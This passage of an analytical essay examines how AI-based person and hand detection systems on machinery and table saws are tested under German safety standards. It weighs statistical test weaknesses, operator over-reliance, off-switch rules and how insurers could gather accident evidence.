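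DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) contains a much more specific test than the general document. A person between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall stands in at least 20 positions around a stationary machine, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. The person faces the sensor, turns sideways or away, and kneels in some positions. In at least ten more positions, an obstacle hides about a third of the body. Every time, the system must detect the person within 300 milliseconds and give a warning.

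Testers also place a cylinder up to a metre tall in at least ten positions, with and without the colour of a high-visibility vest. The system must never mistake it for a person. This test catches software that has learned to detect bright colours instead of people.

The acceptance rule covers only a small number of trials, so a system that sometimes misses people can still pass. The required positions and clothing amount to at least 60 trials. A system that misses one person in 100 would pass 60 trials about 55 per cent of the time. If testers combine every required posture with both sets of clothing, there are roughly 150 trials, and the system would still pass more than 20 per cent of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, which the test person's height and clothing make doubtful.

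The test conditions are also favourable. The machine is stationary, and testers avoid heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke, in which drivers most need help. The tests do not require anyone to lie on the ground, although a worker who has fallen may be unable to get out of the way. After a warning, the driver still has to brake. A machine reversing at two metres per second travels 60 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, and another two metres if the driver takes a second to brake.

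Such a test is reasonable for a class B system, because it screens out poor products and the site must already be acceptably safe without the device. It would be far too weak for a safety function. BG BAU requires a positive assessment for its subsidies, and DGUV Test requires the system to clearly show the operator when person detection is off or no longer working.

### Protection that earns no credit

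Suppose a joinery owns two identical saws with blade guards, and only one has a hand detector in class C. Formally, both saws achieve the same risk reduction, even if the detector prevents nine out of ten injuries. The manufacturer may not use the detector to justify removing the guard, choosing a weaker one or claiming a lower residual risk.

The rule loses none of the detector's benefit as long as joineries still buy it. Insurers encourage them to, and BG BAU's information sheet is a guide to saws that qualify for a subsidy. An insurer can subsidise a device that probably helps even if nobody has proved how often it fails. However, the category gives manufacturers little reason to produce that proof. Meeting PL d would take years of testing, and manufacturers can sell the saw without meeting it as long as the blade guard is compulsory.

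The conventional guard also protects less well in workshops than intended. IFA reports that operators often fail to adjust it correctly. A DGUV analysis of 99 accident reports from 2013 to 2018 found that 21 per cent of the accidents happened after the cut. In about four fifths of these, someone touched the running blade, for example while removing an offcut, mainly because the guard was not properly in place or the operator had not used a push stick. A camera that needs no adjustment could prevent some of these injuries.

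But the camera may also make operators less careful about the guard. Suppose the risk of a blade injury is 1 unit per cut with a properly adjusted guard and 5 without, and joiners adjust it properly for 80 per cent of cuts. The average risk is then 1.8. After buying the camera, they adjust the guard for only 40 per cent of cuts, which would raise the average to 3.4 if the camera prevented no injuries. If it prevents nine out of ten, the average falls to 0.34, and the joiners are still much safer than before.

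When the camera is off, however, joiners face the full 3.4, nearly twice the original risk of 1.8. On these illustrative figures, the camera would have to be off for almost half of all cuts before the average risk returned to 1.8. Over-reliance is therefore most dangerous during jobs done with the camera off and for joiners whose hands the network often misses.

This makes the off switch important. In 2023, BG BAU wrote that operators could not switch Hand Guard off. According to Altendorf, they have been able to disable it temporarily for "clearly defined applications" since August 2025. GS-BAU-70 allows this only as an exception, when switching the system off avoids a problem that the system itself causes, and requires a permanent signal while it is off. The exception is sensible if it stops people from bypassing a device that gets in their way. But if joiners switched the camera off for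 rare operations, such as cutting grooves, they would lose its protection during work that DGUV's analysis found to cause a disproportionate share of accidents.

The testing bodies recognise that operators may become careless. DGUV Test requires an ergonomic design that prevents "negative risk behaviour", but GS-BAU-70 contains no test for this, and a laboratory can hardly observe how a joiner behaves after six months with the saw. Beckers adds that the public image of artificial intelligence can influence what users expect of it. Marketing can also influence these expectations. Altendorf tells readers of a page for schools that pupils who approach the saw "need not be afraid" and that its coloured lights create confidence. A pupil who believes this may treat a green light as permission to reach towards the blade.

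GS-BAU-70 makes the user fully responsible for systems in classes A to C. This is reasonable for a display, which leaves the user time to decide, but less so for a device that acts faster than the user can. If the camera misses a hand that is slipping towards the blade, the joiner has no chance to step in. The manufacturer chose the network's threshold and knows far more than the joiner about what the network misses.

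Better evidence would have to come from accident records. The insurers could compare injuries on saws with and without cameras, if they also recorded whether the guard was in place and the camera switched on. If the ordinary risk of losing a finger is 1 in 500 per saw per year, 1,500 saw-years with cameras and no lost fingers would show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk with a camera is lower. Showing a tenfold reduction would take 15,000 saw-years without a lost finger, or three years with 5,000 saws. The insurers would also have to allow for the possibility that joineries that buy cameras were already more careful than others.
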